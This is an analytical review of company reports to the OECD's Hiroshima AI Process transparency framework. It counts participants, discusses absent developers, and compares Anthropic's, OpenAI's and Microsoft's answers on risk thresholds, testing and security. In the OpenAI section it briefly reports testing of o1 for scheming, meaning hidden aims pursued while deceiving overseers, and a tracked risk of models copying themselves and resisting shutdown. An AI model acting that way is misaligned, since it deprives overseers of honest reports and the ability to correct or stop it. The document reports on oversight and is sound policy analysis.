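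| OpenAI | US | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
| Salesforce | US | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
| xAI | US | No | None | No | None |
| ABEJA | Japan | No | 18 November 2025 | Yes | None |
| Fujitsu | Japan | Yes | 22 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
| Hitachi | Japan | No | 13 November 2025 | No | 2 October 2026 |
| KDDI | Japan | Yes | 18 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
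| NEC | Japan | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
| NTT | Japan | Yes | 11 April 2025 | No | 2 October 2026 |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | Yes | 11 April 2025 | Yes | None |
| Rakuten | Japan | Yes | 23 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
| SoftBank | Japan | Yes | 16 April 2025 | Yes | None |

The OECD calls all these dates publication dates, but in the first round they probably show when each company submitted its report. For example, the current list dates Google's report 18 April 2025, while the OECD's older website dated it 22 April, when, according to CAIDP, the first reports went online. In the second round, 31 reports have the same date, 2 October 2026, because the OECD published them together.

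The list also assigns each report to a quarter, with Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's and OpenAI's in the third. If the quarters show when companies submitted their reports, Anthropic submitted its report in June, within about five weeks of the launch of version 2.0.

Google's name is missing from the copy of the list. In each round, one row for an American organisation has a country and a date but no name. The 2025 row is certainly Google's, since its date and quarter match those on Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The 2026 row is almost certainly Google's too, because the OECD's alphabetical list of pledges for version 2.0 has a similar gap where Google would be, between Fujitsu and the French start-up H Company. The same fault probably removed the name in all three places. If the 2026 row belonged to another company, only three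 of the five American frontier developers from the first round would have returned.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the first round range from 17 to 25, mostly because their authors counted at different times. The dates in the OECD's list account for nearly all the differences:

- **17.** CAIDP gives this number for the first wave on 22 April 2025. It matches the number of reports dated before that day.
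- **19.** Fujitsu and Rakuten followed on 22 and 23 April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first publication, gives the total as 19. (Its list of names has 20 entries, because Rakuten appears twice.)
- **20.** TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services firm, reported on 28 May. The OECD analysed these 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks*, which came out in September.
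- **24.** Milestone, a Danish company, and then Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA reported in October and November, in time for the Brookings study by Bogen and colleagues.
- **25.** Infosys completed the first round on 29 December.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from 23 November 2026, covers the 31 second-round reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Four more organisations, all small or little known, appeared on the list in November, bringing the total so far to 35. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026), dated 1 December, still uses the 31 reports.

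The number of reporting organisations rose from 25 to 35, but the number of American frontier developers among them fell from five to four. Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations had returned by the end of November, counting Google, and 19 newcomers had joined them. Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, which had submitted none in the first round. The only American newcomers were Felaris Global and SUHUL LLC, neither of which is a frontier developer.

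A simple count also gives every report the same weight. Bogen and colleagues classed three of their 24 organisations as micro-enterprises, with fewer than ten employees. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both rounds, so it counts as much as OpenAI and more than Amazon in the OECD's totals.

### Pledges and delivery

When the OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025, 13 companies had promised to report. Six were American, seven were Japanese, and none came from the other five G7 countries. Seven of the 13 have reports dated on or before 15 April, the OECD's date for first submissions, and five more followed within eight days.

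Amazon was the exception, with a report dated 31 October, six and a half months after the OECD's date of 15 April. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so Amazon broke no rule. But it had pledged to complete the "inaugural framework", and Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records 15 April as the close of the inaugural round. Amazon very likely knew the form already, since its cloud business had advised on the draft. Because of the delay, the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports and the interviews by Ema and colleagues both omit one of the largest American developers.

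The pledges for version 2.0 were far less reliable. The OECD announced "more than 50" in May 2026, and its list of pledges has 55 names and a gap where Google would be. Counting Google, only 21 of the 56 organisations had reports on the OECD's site by 30 November. Those without reports include Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA, Capgemini, Sopra Steria, Zalando and Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of large models.

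It may be too early to call these pledges broken. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analytical review, but it now says that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform a forthcoming analysis. Some organisations may be waiting for the later date. Many are also new to the process, while some of the 13 companies that pledged in 2025 had already helped to develop the form.

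The lack of a pledge is also a poor guide to which organisations reported. Fourteen of the 35 second-round reports came from organisations that were not on the May list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi. Anthropic returned without making a public pledge, and Amazon has not returned despite making one.

Three of the original 13 companies, Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not submitted a second report by the end of November, although the OECD requires one at least every 12 months. Amazon was a month late, and the other two were more than seven months late. According to the dates in the list, every company that first reported in April 2025, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also missed the limit, because none submitted a second report before June 2026. The OECD was about to replace the form, so it could hardly have enforced the limit strictly.

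### The task force that advised on the form

Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire completed it in the first round. Ema and colleagues name all 17, and a comparison with the OECD's list shows that Anthropic, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI reported. So did Google, which had two places on the task force (one for Google DeepMind), and Amazon, whose cloud business had one. If each company's report covers all its places, eight of the 17 members reported, just under half.

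The other nine were Databricks, DFKI, iGenius, Leonardo, LNE, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenText and SaferAI. Some of these, such as the metrology laboratory LNE, the German research centre DFKI and SaferAI, had little to report as developers. OpenText, a Canadian software company, reported in the second round. The only American companies among the nine are Meta and Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses.

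### The absence of Meta and xAI

Meta's absence is harder to explain than xAI's. Meta knew the questionnaire from the task force, and it had already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports. Of the seven companies that made those commitments, all but Meta and Inflection, a much smaller company, have since reported to the OECD. xAI took no part in the task force or the commitments, so it had less connection to the process from the start.

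Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have given a public reason for not reporting. Bogen and colleagues sought the views of organisations that knew the framework but had not reported, and they describe several obstacles without attributing them to particular companies. One is the time it takes to decide what to include, which matters to a small firm but can't be much of a burden for Meta. Another is that some specialised firms thought the form was meant for developers of foundation models, which doesn't explain why Meta and xAI haven't reported, since both develop such models.

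The point about reputation is more plausible here. A company may see little benefit in reporting if outsiders can't tell its practices from its competitors', and it may not want a closer comparison that would expose gaps. Either reason could apply to Meta or xAI, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, so a general refusal to join voluntary schemes would not explain why they have not reported to the OECD. The accord includes outside audits but apparently no publication. Nvidia, another signatory, has not reported either, so three of the accord's six companies have never completed the OECD questionnaire. Meta and xAI also publish their own frontier safety frameworks, so they do not avoid all public disclosure.

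Absence from the OECD's list is also not a reliable sign of weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a non-profit concerned with AI risk grades developers, places Meta fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition and directly behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral AI, which pledged to report on version 2.0, came last. The index is one organisation's judgement, but it gives no reason to assume that the companies on the OECD's list are the safer ones.

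### What a voluntary scheme can do about absence

The OECD can't make Meta or xAI explain why they don't report, and the threat of removal from its list of participants has no effect on a company that never joined. It does not publish a list of eligible developers that have not joined, so readers have to compare the participants against their own list of companies to see which are missing.

The OECD could easily improve the framework by publishing a list of the largest developers in eligible countries that shows which have reported, without grading anyone's answers. Companies might object to this as pressure, and the OECD, which depends on their goodwill, may not want to provoke them. But journalists or researchers could compile the same list from public information.

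Most other proposals aim to make participation more attractive. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's blog, suggests a logo for participants, an annual summit to present good practice, and an effort to interest institutional investors. The logo and summit would probably appeal most to small firms that need to build a reputation. Investors could have more influence on Meta, which is publicly traded, if they came to care about the reports.

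Bogen and colleagues go further, proposing that governments in the Friends Group and large corporate customers consider whether a company has published a meaningful report when they award contracts or funding. This is the most promising of the proposals because it would penalize companies that don't report, and it wouldn't need new legislation. Japan could try it in its public purchasing. The US government is the obvious buyer to influence American developers, but it has shown no sign of wanting to use its contracts this way.

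The OECD's findings cover only organisations that chose to report, and Amazon, Meta and xAI are not among them. Russo and Choi write that 26 of the 31 organisations in their analysis build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 (77 percent) have specific practices for identifying the risks. Companies with weak controls may well be less willing to volunteer a report, and if so, the share across the whole industry would be lower. The OECD nevertheless presents the second round as evidence on "the organisations developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems", although the respondents include a preparatory school and exclude some of the largest American developers.

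## Anthropic's reports

In its first report to the OECD, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered 33 of the 39 questions by referring readers to another page. This was nearly always its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. The hub contains a good deal of information, but Anthropic has rewritten it several times since April 2025. The same answers now lead to different text, and in one case to what looks like a reversed policy.

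### Counting the answers

The report that Anthropic (2025) submitted on 15 April is ten pages long, and the OECD's questions fill much of it. In the count below, an answer has content of its own if it responds to the question with at least one fact about Anthropic. The rest are answers by reference, even if they briefly describe the linked page.

| Section of version 1 | Questions | Answers with content of their own | Answers by reference |
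|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1 (1d) | 7 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 1 (3a) | 4 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 3 (4a, 4b, 4f) | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 1 (5a) | 1 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 0 | 4 |
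| Total | 39 | 6 | 33 |

Answer 7c, on the UN Sustainable Development Goals, is borderline. Anthropic refers to a section of the hub and adds that the section highlights its use of Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. This describes the linked page and has little to do with the question, but a generous reader could count it and get seven. Answer 1d is only the word "yes", so a strict reader could exclude it and get five.

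These are the facts that Anthropic states in the six answers:

- **Incident reports (1d).** It uses them, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks.
- **Publications (3a).** It publishes a model card, a system card or an addendum with each model release. It also claims that its public documents include everything on the OECD's list, from red-teaming results to the limits of each model.
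- **Legal form (4a).** It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one.
- **Staff training (4b).** All staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. New staff also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's frontier safety framework, and hear updates on it at company-wide meetings.
- **Sharing with competitors (4f).** As a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it has signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.
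- **Notice to users (5a).** It tells people that Claude is an AI when they sign up and in its terms of service, and reminds them during conversations that Claude can make mistakes.

The answers on staff training and the Frontier Model Forum are the most useful. Outsiders can easily find out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it is harder for them to learn how a company teaches its staff about its safety policy.

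Anthropic also repeats its references, citing the hub's section on risk assessments in reply to six questions. It uses the same sentence to answer the OECD's questions about what it does to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks (6d) and to increase the benefits (7a).

### Risk, testing and model weights

Anthropic answers the three questions that would best allow a comparison with other developers only by naming sections of the hub. For question 1a, on how the company defines types of risk, it names "Risk Identification". For 1c, on testing before release, it names "Internal and External Risk Assessments". It answers all of 2g, including 2g.ii on model weights, with one sentence that names two sections.

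An archived copy of the hub (Anthropic, 2024) is probably close to what a reader who followed the links saw that April. Its last-updated date is November 2024, but it mentions research launched in February 2025 and has the section names that Anthropic uses in the report.

The material Anthropic linked to for question 1a explained that the company had set "capability thresholds" for two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI that carries out AI research on its own. Anthropic believed that a model with such capabilities, under its existing safeguards, "would present intolerable levels of risk". This comes close to defining the "unreasonable risks" in the OECD's question, and Anthropic could have included it in the form in two sentences.

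The page linked under 1c was less informative. Anthropic listed nine techniques there, including red-teaming, threat modelling and outside evaluation by the British and American government institutes and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It wrote that "we may employ the following techniques", so readers could not tell which ones it had used on any particular model. Anthropic also did not describe on that page what result would stop a release.

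The section Anthropic cited for question 2g, "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", did not answer 2g.ii. Anthropic did not mention model weights there, and it mentioned insiders only in the heading. The closest answer was in a section it cited for question 2c, where it said that it protects models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. The OECD's staff would not have caught the mismatch, since they check only that a link opens.

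### How the linked pages changed

By 23 July 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the page, several of these answers led to different text.

| Question | Linked text in the archived copy | Linked text in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, types of risk | Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research; a statement of what makes risk "intolerable" | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research; no such statement |
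| 1c, testing | Nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ" | The same nine, with small changes |
| 2f, privacy | By default, no training on users' prompts or Claude's replies | Customers can opt out of training |
| 2g, security | No mention of model weights | A reference to a separate compliance framework that covers model weights |

The privacy answer changed the most for ordinary users. In the archived copy, Anthropic promised not to train on their data by default, explicitly including people on free accounts. Users now have a right to opt out, which implies that training is the default for at least some customers. Anthropic's answer to 2f on the OECD's website still dates from April 2025 and has the same link.

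Some of the changes were improvements. The page now covers model weights, though only by reference. By August 2025, about four months after the report, Anthropic had added a description of how employees can report safety concerns, including anonymously, and had removed the sentence about "intolerable" risk. Anthropic has also reworded headings that it cites in 12 of its 39 answers, although readers can still work out which section it means with some effort.

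The Brookings reviewers warned about this problem, and it had already come up before Anthropic filed its report. In early March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments of July 2023 had disappeared from the hub. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), the page was previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", so the commitments may have dropped out when Anthropic reorganised it for the hub's launch on 27 February.

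Anthropic did not deny the removal, and several hours after TechCrunch published the story, it sent the site a statement. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reproduces it: "We remain committed to the voluntary AI commitments established under the Biden Administration." Anthropic also promised to add a section showing where its work matched those commitments. In a copy of the hub dated 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) lists the 2023 White House commitments fourth of eight sets. It labels most sections as relating to the G7 code but none as relating to the White House commitments, so it seems to have kept its promise only in part.

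The removal did therefore happen, but it was a change to a web page, and there is no evidence that Anthropic stopped doing what it had promised. The G7 code has become more prominent on the hub, where it comes first in the August 2025 list. In 2026 Anthropic also mentions it in a new section on corporate governance.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The largest change concerns question 4a. The OECD asks how a company has built risk management into its governance, and when and under what circumstances it updates its policies. Anthropic cited its legal form and the hub's section on the RSP. It did not name a version of the RSP or answer the part about updates.

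Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had come into force two weeks earlier, on 31 March 2025. In the opening summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic calls it a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains how the commitment worked in the first version. Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

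Anthropic moved away from its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026. The policy has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular Risk Reports, which outsiders are to review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

An AI safety newsletter, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes the change as part of a trend in which frontier developers weaken their promises as the profits at stake grow. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends it, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The new policy is plainly a weaker promise of restraint than the old one, but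 it may well produce more public information, because Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

Readers of Anthropic's report on the OECD hub would not learn any of this. The report mentions the February 2026 update in one sentence, as reflecting Anthropic's "current understanding of AI", and does not mention the pause. It also keeps an older sentence promising additional safeguards when models reach certain thresholds, which makes the policy look more continuous than it is.

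Anthropic lists every version of the policy with its date on its page about the policy, and marks up the changes in most of them. Six new versions came into force between the filing of the report and July 2026. A reader can work out from the list that the answer to 4a referred to version 2.1 in April 2025, but Anthropic could have made this unnecessary by naming the version in its answer.

### The case for answering by reference

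Anthropic has a reasonable argument for working this way. When it launched the hub, Anthropic (2025) said it wanted to address the growing number of transparency schemes that each require separate documentation. The eight sets of commitments it lists overlap heavily, so keeping one page for all of them avoids duplicate text and conflicting versions. Readers who follow the link also see the company's current practice instead of last year's.

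A link can also lead to much more detail than a company would put in a form. In answer to the question on intellectual property (2e), Anthropic cites the training data section of the system card for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the best kind of reference in the report, because a system card covers one model and is less likely to change when company policy does. The hub also opened with figures that the OECD does not request, such as how many accounts Anthropic had banned and how many appeals had succeeded.

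Anthropic left the form almost empty, but it could have copied the relevant passages from the hub into the report and added the link, since most are only a few sentences long. It now archives the page every six months, which helps, but the archives can miss a change like the one in March 2025. The links in the OECD report still go to the live page.

An OECD report could permanently record what a company claimed on a given date, which the hub can't do. This matters because the OECD can remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its own report, which is its only sanction that concerns substance. Anthropic's report contains few statements that the company could contradict. If Anthropic had written in April 2025 that it would pause without adequate safeguards, version 3.0 would have given critics a clear case to bring to the OECD.

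### The second report

Searches did not turn up the text of Anthropic's second report, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026, so it cannot yet be compared with the 2025 answers. Anthropic probably stated more in the form itself this time, since version 2.0 has tick boxes for many company practices. Companies can still answer the open questions with a link, including those on risk thresholds and on who can approve a release.

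If Anthropic did so again, its answers may have been out of date before they became public. Assuming it filed the report in June, version 3.3 of the RSP was in force at the time. Version 3.4 replaced it on 8 July, Anthropic updated the hub on 23 July, and it released a new Risk Report on 14 August, seven weeks before the OECD published the answers.

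## OpenAI's reports

OpenAI wrote out most of its first report to the OECD in full, whereas Anthropic had mostly linked to its own website. Readers can therefore see what OpenAI claimed in April 2025 even if it has since rewritten its web pages. But OpenAI had already published most of the report's precise facts elsewhere. The main part that looks new, an account of how the company manages risk in general, contains little detail.

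The report that OpenAI (2025) submitted on 15 April is 30 pages long. By the page counts of Bogen and colleagues, that is three times the length of Anthropic's report and half the length of Microsoft's. Of the 39 answers, 35 contain at least some text responding to the question. The other four (1f, 3e, 6b and 6c) only refer the reader to another answer in the same report. No answer consists solely of a reference to an outside document, although 3c, on privacy policies, is little more than a list of links.

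One of the cross-references leads to the wrong place. In question 6c, the OECD asks about joint projects and investments in AI safety and in tools for evaluating risk. OpenAI refers the reader to 5b, where it describes labels and watermarks for AI-generated images, video and audio. Its answer to 1h, where it discusses its work with government safety institutes, is more relevant.

The longest answer in the report, 7d, is about good causes. OpenAI describes a farming assistant that a charity is introducing in 12 Indian states and a learning app being tested in ten Kenyan schools, both built on its models. Its answers on security contain no details as specific as these.

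Readers can check some of OpenAI's statements, such as the number of people who tested a model, against a public record. Many more describe processes without giving figures, such as the statement that only staff whose roles require it have access to unreleased models. An employee or an auditor could confirm those, but an ordinary reader can't. The rest are assurances too vague for anyone to prove wrong. For example, OpenAI calls its red-teaming "rigorous" and its handling of vulnerabilities "mature", and says it acts "promptly" when it finds a problem.

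### Risk levels and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI begins its answer to question 1a, on how it defines types of risk, with the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks several categories of risk and records each model's capability and "post-mitigation risk" in a scorecard. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it deploys a model that scores "High" for capability, or further develops one that scores "Critical".

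This properly answers the OECD's question about "unreasonable" risks, because it gives two levels and a consequence for each. However, OpenAI does not explain what a model must be able to do to reach either level.

The definitions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which has the same date as the report. There OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for three "tracked categories":

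- **Biology and chemistry.** A model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
- **Cybersecurity.** A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
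- **AI self-improvement.** High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research.

Copying even one of these thresholds into the form would have made answer 1a much more informative.

It is also unclear at first which version of the framework OpenAI was describing to the OECD. Answer 1a gives the rule from version 2 in almost the same words. But some of the vocabulary, such as "scorecard" and "post-mitigation", comes from the first version (December 2023), when OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI does not use these terms to explain the levels in version 2. In answer 1b, OpenAI also lists "model autonomy" among the dangers it tests for under the framework, though it treats this as a former term in version 2. Perhaps staff drafted the report while the framework was still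 under revision and then updated only the main rule.

The old term no longer matches OpenAI's categories. In version 2, OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts and made only self-improvement a tracked category. The other two became "research categories", dangers that OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. One of the two is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. Help with nuclear and radiological weapons is also a research category.

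The G7's code lists self-replicating models and nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that testing should address. OpenAI's report on the code does not mention that the policy OpenAI published the same day leaves both out of the categories it tracks most closely. A tracked category has to meet five criteria, including that testers can measure the capability, and OpenAI says some of its research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI could have explained this briefly in its report to the OECD.

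Answer 1a also describes the consequences of reaching the Critical level more mildly than the framework does. In version 2, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them in April 2025, so it would have had to halt development of any model that reached the level then. The requirement in the OECD report has much the same effect, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had the safeguards ready.

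The report has a similar gap on who decides whether to release a model. In answer 4a, OpenAI says that a group of senior leaders reviews safety tests and safeguards before major launches and makes recommendations to management. In the framework, OpenAI names this group the Safety Advisory Group and adds that the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The report leaves out that addition, so readers can't tell from it whether the safety reviewers can stop a launch.

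### Testing, and where the facts came from

In answer 1c, on testing before release, OpenAI describes red-teaming by people and by automated systems. It draws on a standing network of outside experts and on independent laboratories, and sometimes repeats the tests when its infrastructure or the threats change. OpenAI describes most of these procedures without giving figures. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, it does give the number of outside testers, the languages they spoke and the countries they came from. It also says they had access to successive versions of the model for several months before release.

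These are the main facts in the report that a reader could check, with the source that OpenAI itself provides for each:

| Statement | Answer | OpenAI's source | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages and from 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o | 1c | GPT-4o system card | Almost certainly |
| Apollo and METR tested the model o1 | 1c | o1 system card | Yes |
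| OpenAI made voluntary agreements with the US and UK safety institutes in August 2024 | 1h | None | Yes for the US, probably for the UK |
| The security firm SpecterOps simulates attacks on OpenAI's systems | 2a | OpenAI post on security | Probably |
| OpenAI has published six measures for securing AI infrastructure | 2g | OpenAI post on infrastructure | Yes |
| An independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year | 2g | None | Unclear |
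| A board set up with Microsoft reviews some launches | 4a | None | Probably |

None of the facts about testing is clearly new. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for a "detailed description", so the figures had almost certainly been published before. They were also becoming outdated. In answer 3a, OpenAI mentions system cards for newer releases, including GPT-4.5 and the Deep Research tool, but it doesn't give the number of outside testers for any of them.

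OpenAI lists the kinds of tests run on o1 but not the results, which readers have to look up in the system card. Apollo, a research organisation, tested the model for scheming, which broadly means pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge of it. METR tested how well the model could act on its own and carry out AI research. OpenAI says it includes outside findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant", so it decides which of them to include.

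The agreements with the two governments' institutes are among the more useful facts in the report because they show that people outside the company had a formal way to access its models. OpenAI says it worked with both institutes but does not say which models they examined or what they found. It filed the report two months before the Commerce Department renamed the American institute.

OpenAI is vaguer about what happens after a bad test result. In 2b, it writes that testing informs "deployment gating decisions" and often leads to retraining or extra safeguards in the product. It gives no example of a release it delayed or cancelled because of a test, and it doesn't specify any result that would automatically stop a release.

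Even where the report repeats old material, it is convenient for newcomers. The transparency section ends with links to 11 system cards and one addendum, from the image generator DALL·E 2 to GPT-4o's image generation. OpenAI also explains that the system cards describe training data only at a high level because it wants to protect its trade secrets (3d). That explanation is more honest than a general claim to be transparent, and readers know not to look for more.

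### Model weights and secure testing

OpenAI directly answers question 2g.ii, on the protection of model weights. It says it treats unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limits access to people who need it, and handles the weights only in secured environments. The protections include physical security at data centres, cryptography, real-time monitoring, layered network defences and checks on suppliers. A dedicated team deals with insider threats, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the programme.

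OpenAI's answer is clearly better than Anthropic's, which led to a section of its website that did not mention weights. OpenAI's answer is still a list of measures that most large technology companies would claim. OpenAI does not say how many people have access or what kind of attacker it expects to keep out. Some secrecy is reasonable here, but OpenAI could have said whether it met its own security standard without helping a thief. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI requires models that reach the High level to have security controls that meet a "High standard", which it sets out in an appendix. It does not mention this standard in the report.

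OpenAI lists six measures for protecting advanced AI infrastructure, including "trusted computing" for AI chips and stronger isolation of networks. It says it has "published" these measures, but does not claim in the report to have put all six in place.

Answer 2c, on secure testing environments, has a different weakness, because OpenAI does not mention limiting what the model itself can reach, for instance by cutting the test environment off from the internet. OpenAI says it restricts access to approved users, keeps logs and monitors activity. These measures mostly keep unauthorised people away from an unreleased model. The OECD did not ask specifically about limiting the model's reach in version 1, but question 8 of version 2.0 has boxes for network isolation and limits on outgoing internet access.

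### The enterprise risk process

The second half of answer 1a describes what OpenAI calls its enterprise risk framework, a general system for managing the company's risks. OpenAI sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security, reputation or operations. It then judges how likely each risk is and how badly it could affect users, the public and OpenAI. The company can accept a risk, require measures to reduce it, or find it unacceptable. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must redesign the system, escalate the decision or avoid the risk.

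According to answer 2h, staff record each risk, assign it to someone and track it until they resolve it. According to answer 2g, executives and the board receive reports on security risks through the same process.

OpenAI gives no link for any of its description of the enterprise process. In the Preparedness Framework, it describes a quite different risk assessment, which considers whether a capability could lead to severe harm and leaves out compliance and reputation. The enterprise process is therefore the information that OpenAI most likely first made public through the OECD, though parts of it may have appeared elsewhere.

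Its value is modest because the steps would fit a bank or an airline equally well, and OpenAI gives neither the thresholds nor an example of a risk it refused to take. OpenAI says it records risks in "our risk register or GRC platform" (governance, risk and compliance). It must know which it uses, so the phrase reads like unfinished template text.

More seriously, OpenAI does not explain how the enterprise process relates to the Preparedness Framework. It does not say whether a model at the High level could still count as an acceptable risk to the company once it has safeguards, or which process takes priority if managers disagree with the safety reviewers. OpenAI also counts damage to its own reputation alongside harm to the public, without saying how it weighs one against the other.

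In 1e, OpenAI concedes that some risks are hard to quantify, that it relies on expert judgement for those, and that risk scores may need rechecking as a system changes. In 4h, it says that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is still "under review for future alignment", which suggests that it had not yet adopted the standard. In 6d, it describes much of its research on AI's economic and social effects as preliminary. That answer does not mention environmental risks, although the OECD's question also covers them.

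### The second report

The OECD lists OpenAI's second report under the name OpenAI Opco, LLC. As with Anthropic's, searches did not find the text, so it is unclear what OpenAI added, dropped or made more precise, or what it wrote about AI agents. But OpenAI's 2025 answers show where the new form was likely to make a difference.

OpenAI's answers on risk thresholds (1A) and on who can approve a release (2A) could improve the most. OpenAI had published both in its own framework by April 2025 but left them out of its first report, so it could answer the new questions largely by copying from that framework.

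The checkboxes in 11.C would add little about model weights. OpenAI had already told the OECD that it limits access by role and keeps weights in secure environments. The checkboxes could also show whether it uses specialised security hardware and whether it requires confidentiality agreements from staff and contractors. Any further detail would have to come from the open question, 11.E.

The new form could produce a less informative answer about government testing. In 2025 OpenAI named the American and British institutes. In question 2, the OECD asks only for a yes or no on whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part. If OpenAI answered yes, a reader could not tell whether the American government was still testing its models or only the British one.

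OpenAI had more room to improve on AI agents than on any other topic. Its first report had one sentence about them, in 2a, on monitoring systems that "track and enforce safe behavior" in real time, and a link to the system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The boxes in question 14.A of version 2.0 should at least show which kinds of control OpenAI claims to have. The OECD also invites companies to discuss agents in their open answers to 1A (risk thresholds), 7A (risk management) and 19.A (transparency), but only as an option or "where relevant". OpenAI could therefore tick every control in 14.A without explaining how any of them work.

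## The reports of Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft, Google and Amazon mostly answered the OECD in their own words, as OpenAI had. Microsoft's report is the longest of the first round, but the extra pages contain more about its staff, procedures and products than about how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to withhold it. Amazon's report is the shortest of the three, but only Amazon names the outside organisations that tested a particular model for dangerous capabilities.

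Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models and sell cloud computing and AI to other businesses. Ema and colleagues identified business customers as one of five audiences in their interviews. Much of what the three companies wrote would suit a buyer comparing suppliers.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 15 April 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Pages | 60 | 28 | 23 |
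| What it covers | The whole company | The whole company | Mainly the Nova models |
| Role in which the company writes | Developer and deployer | Both, but mostly developer | Developer and deployer |
| Answers by reference, out of 39 | 2 (3e, 4c) | 3 (3c, 3d, 4c) | 8 (2a, 2b, 2g, 3b, 3c, 3d, 4e, 4f) |
| Vaguest answer | 3b, on sharing test results | 2b, on acting on test results | 4h, on technical standards |

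The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues. The count of answers follows the rule used for Anthropic's report, though some cases are debatable. Amazon's 2a, 3b and 4f give a sentence or two of general description before the link, and a generous reader could accept them. A strict reader might also reject 2c, where Amazon says it tests models in secure environments but leaves the details to another document. On any reasonable count, all three companies are far below Anthropic's 33.

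### Microsoft

In the report that Microsoft (2025) submitted, the answer to question 1a, on types of risk, begins badly. It has four introductory paragraphs, and the second repeats the first word for word. After that it becomes one of the best answers to the question from any American frontier developer. Microsoft summarises its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its frontier safety framework, and lists three capabilities that it tracks:

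- **Weapons.** The model gives significant help to someone trying to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** It gives significant help to someone trying to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Autonomy.** It completes expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research and development.

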